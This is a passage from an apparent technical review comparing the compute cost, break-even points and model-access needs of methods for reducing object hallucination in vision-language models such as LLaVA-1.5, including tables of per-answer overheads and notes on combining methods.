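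Yu, Xu and colleagues chose a text-only model to label their classifier's training data because it was cheaper. The classifier then checked new answers without further fees. A developer could reuse the classifier for another LVLM, but it learned from LLaVA-1.5's mistakes and might miss other kinds.

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) concludes that labels cost far more than training. In its example, training an 8-billion-parameter text model on 10,000 examples took an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour. The paper puts this at $0.00001 per example, but its figures give $0.000175. Even at the higher figure, training costs less than labels, which cost $0.001 to $0.01 each from a language model and $0.50 to $1.00 each from a person.

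The conclusion is less certain for LVLMs. At the same hourly price, training LLaVA-1.5 with APASI would cost about $0.0036 per sample, which is within the price range of automatic labels. Human labels would still make up most of the total cost.

A more complex loss can also make training slower. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) describes a method that measures how much each word depends on the image during training. This adds about 20% to training time but uses no extra GPU memory. On LLaVA-1.5, starting the method halfway through training worked as well as using it from the beginning (CHAIR-s of 51.2% and 51.4%), so developers could probably avoid about half of the added time.

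### When training becomes cheaper

If training takes H GPU-hours and another method adds d GPU-seconds to each answer, their costs are equal after this many answers:

N = 3,600 × H / d

EMPO's longer run took 96 GPU-hours, or 345,600 GPU-seconds, so N = 345,600 / d. The table applies this formula to the measured times above. The figures for value replacement and AUE come from Qwen2.5-VL.

| Method | Extra seconds per answer | Answers before training is cheaper |
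|---|---|---|
| Value replacement | 0.11 | 3.1 million |
| ONLY | 0.23 | 1.5 million |
| VCD | 3.50 | 99,000 |
| Woodpecker | 7.21 | 48,000 |
| Kestrel | 17.97 | 19,000 |
| OPERA | 21.23 | 16,000 |
| AUE | 30.86 | 11,000 |

If developers replace the model every six months, Kestrel costs more than training when users ask more than about 105 questions a day, and VCD costs more above about 540. A busy service would reach either six-month total within days. For a researcher captioning a few thousand images once, almost any method in the table would be better than training.

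These rough estimates treat an hour on any GPU as equal and leave out labelling, failed training runs and staff wages. At $1 each, 4,800 human labels would cost as much as 2,700 GPU-hours at $1.75 an hour, raising Kestrel's break-even point from 19,000 answers to about 570,000. The estimates also don't account for how much each method reduces hallucination, so the cheapest method may not be the best value.

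### Who can use each method

Many of the methods that use the least compute require the most access to the model. Value replacement adds a tenth of a second on Qwen2.5-VL, but only someone who can run the model and change its code can use it.

| What the user can reach | Methods that work |
|---|---|
| Text replies only | Woodpecker, Kestrel, MARINE's object list as an ordinary prompt |
| The score of every candidate token, and control over which one comes next | VCD, DeGF, TTH, MARINE's full method |
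| Attention or hidden states during generation | OPERA, PAI, CAAC, DMAS, value replacement, VGD, CLOSE |
| The weights | Nullu, MPD and all kinds of fine-tuning |

Kestrel is in the first row because it uses the LVLM only through prompts and replies. With a commercial model, the user would pay for each call and still need a GPU for SAM 3.

The methods in the second row change the choice of each word before the model writes the next one, so an interface that only returns the probabilities of a finished answer isn't enough. VCD also needs scores for the same partial answer with a second image.

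A customer can do some kinds of fine-tuning through a provider's tuning service, without access to the weights. If the service accepts example answers or preference pairs, the customer can collect the model's own answers, have a verifier rank them and upload the pairs. Obliviate and OPA-DPO add their own terms to the training loss, so they would need a service that allows custom loss terms or a model with downloadable weights.

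### Combining methods

Methods that act at different stages can run together. Kim and colleagues added value replacement to four other methods on LLaVA-1.5. CHAIR-i fell from 13.5% to 10.6% with OPERA, from 14.9% to 12.9% with VCD, from 9.6% to 7.5% with PAI, and from 7.9% to 5.9% with the attention method from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*. Value replacement adds almost no time, so each combination runs about as fast as the other method alone. Combining two slow methods would be much less attractive, since running VCD's second pass for each of OPERA's candidate sentences would roughly double OPERA's already long running time.

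Fine-tuning combines most easily with verifiers that use only the finished text, because they work the same way whichever model produced it. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states that steering vectors and some classifiers rely on, which makes existing ones harder to reuse, so it is better to build them afterwards.

A slow verifier also becomes more practical if it checks only doubtful answers. If a quick test sent one answer in ten to Kestrel, the average delay would fall from 18 seconds to 1.8, and the break-even point with training would rise to about 190,000 answers. The quick test would have to be good at finding errors, though, which may be hard because LVLMs are often confident about objects that aren't there.
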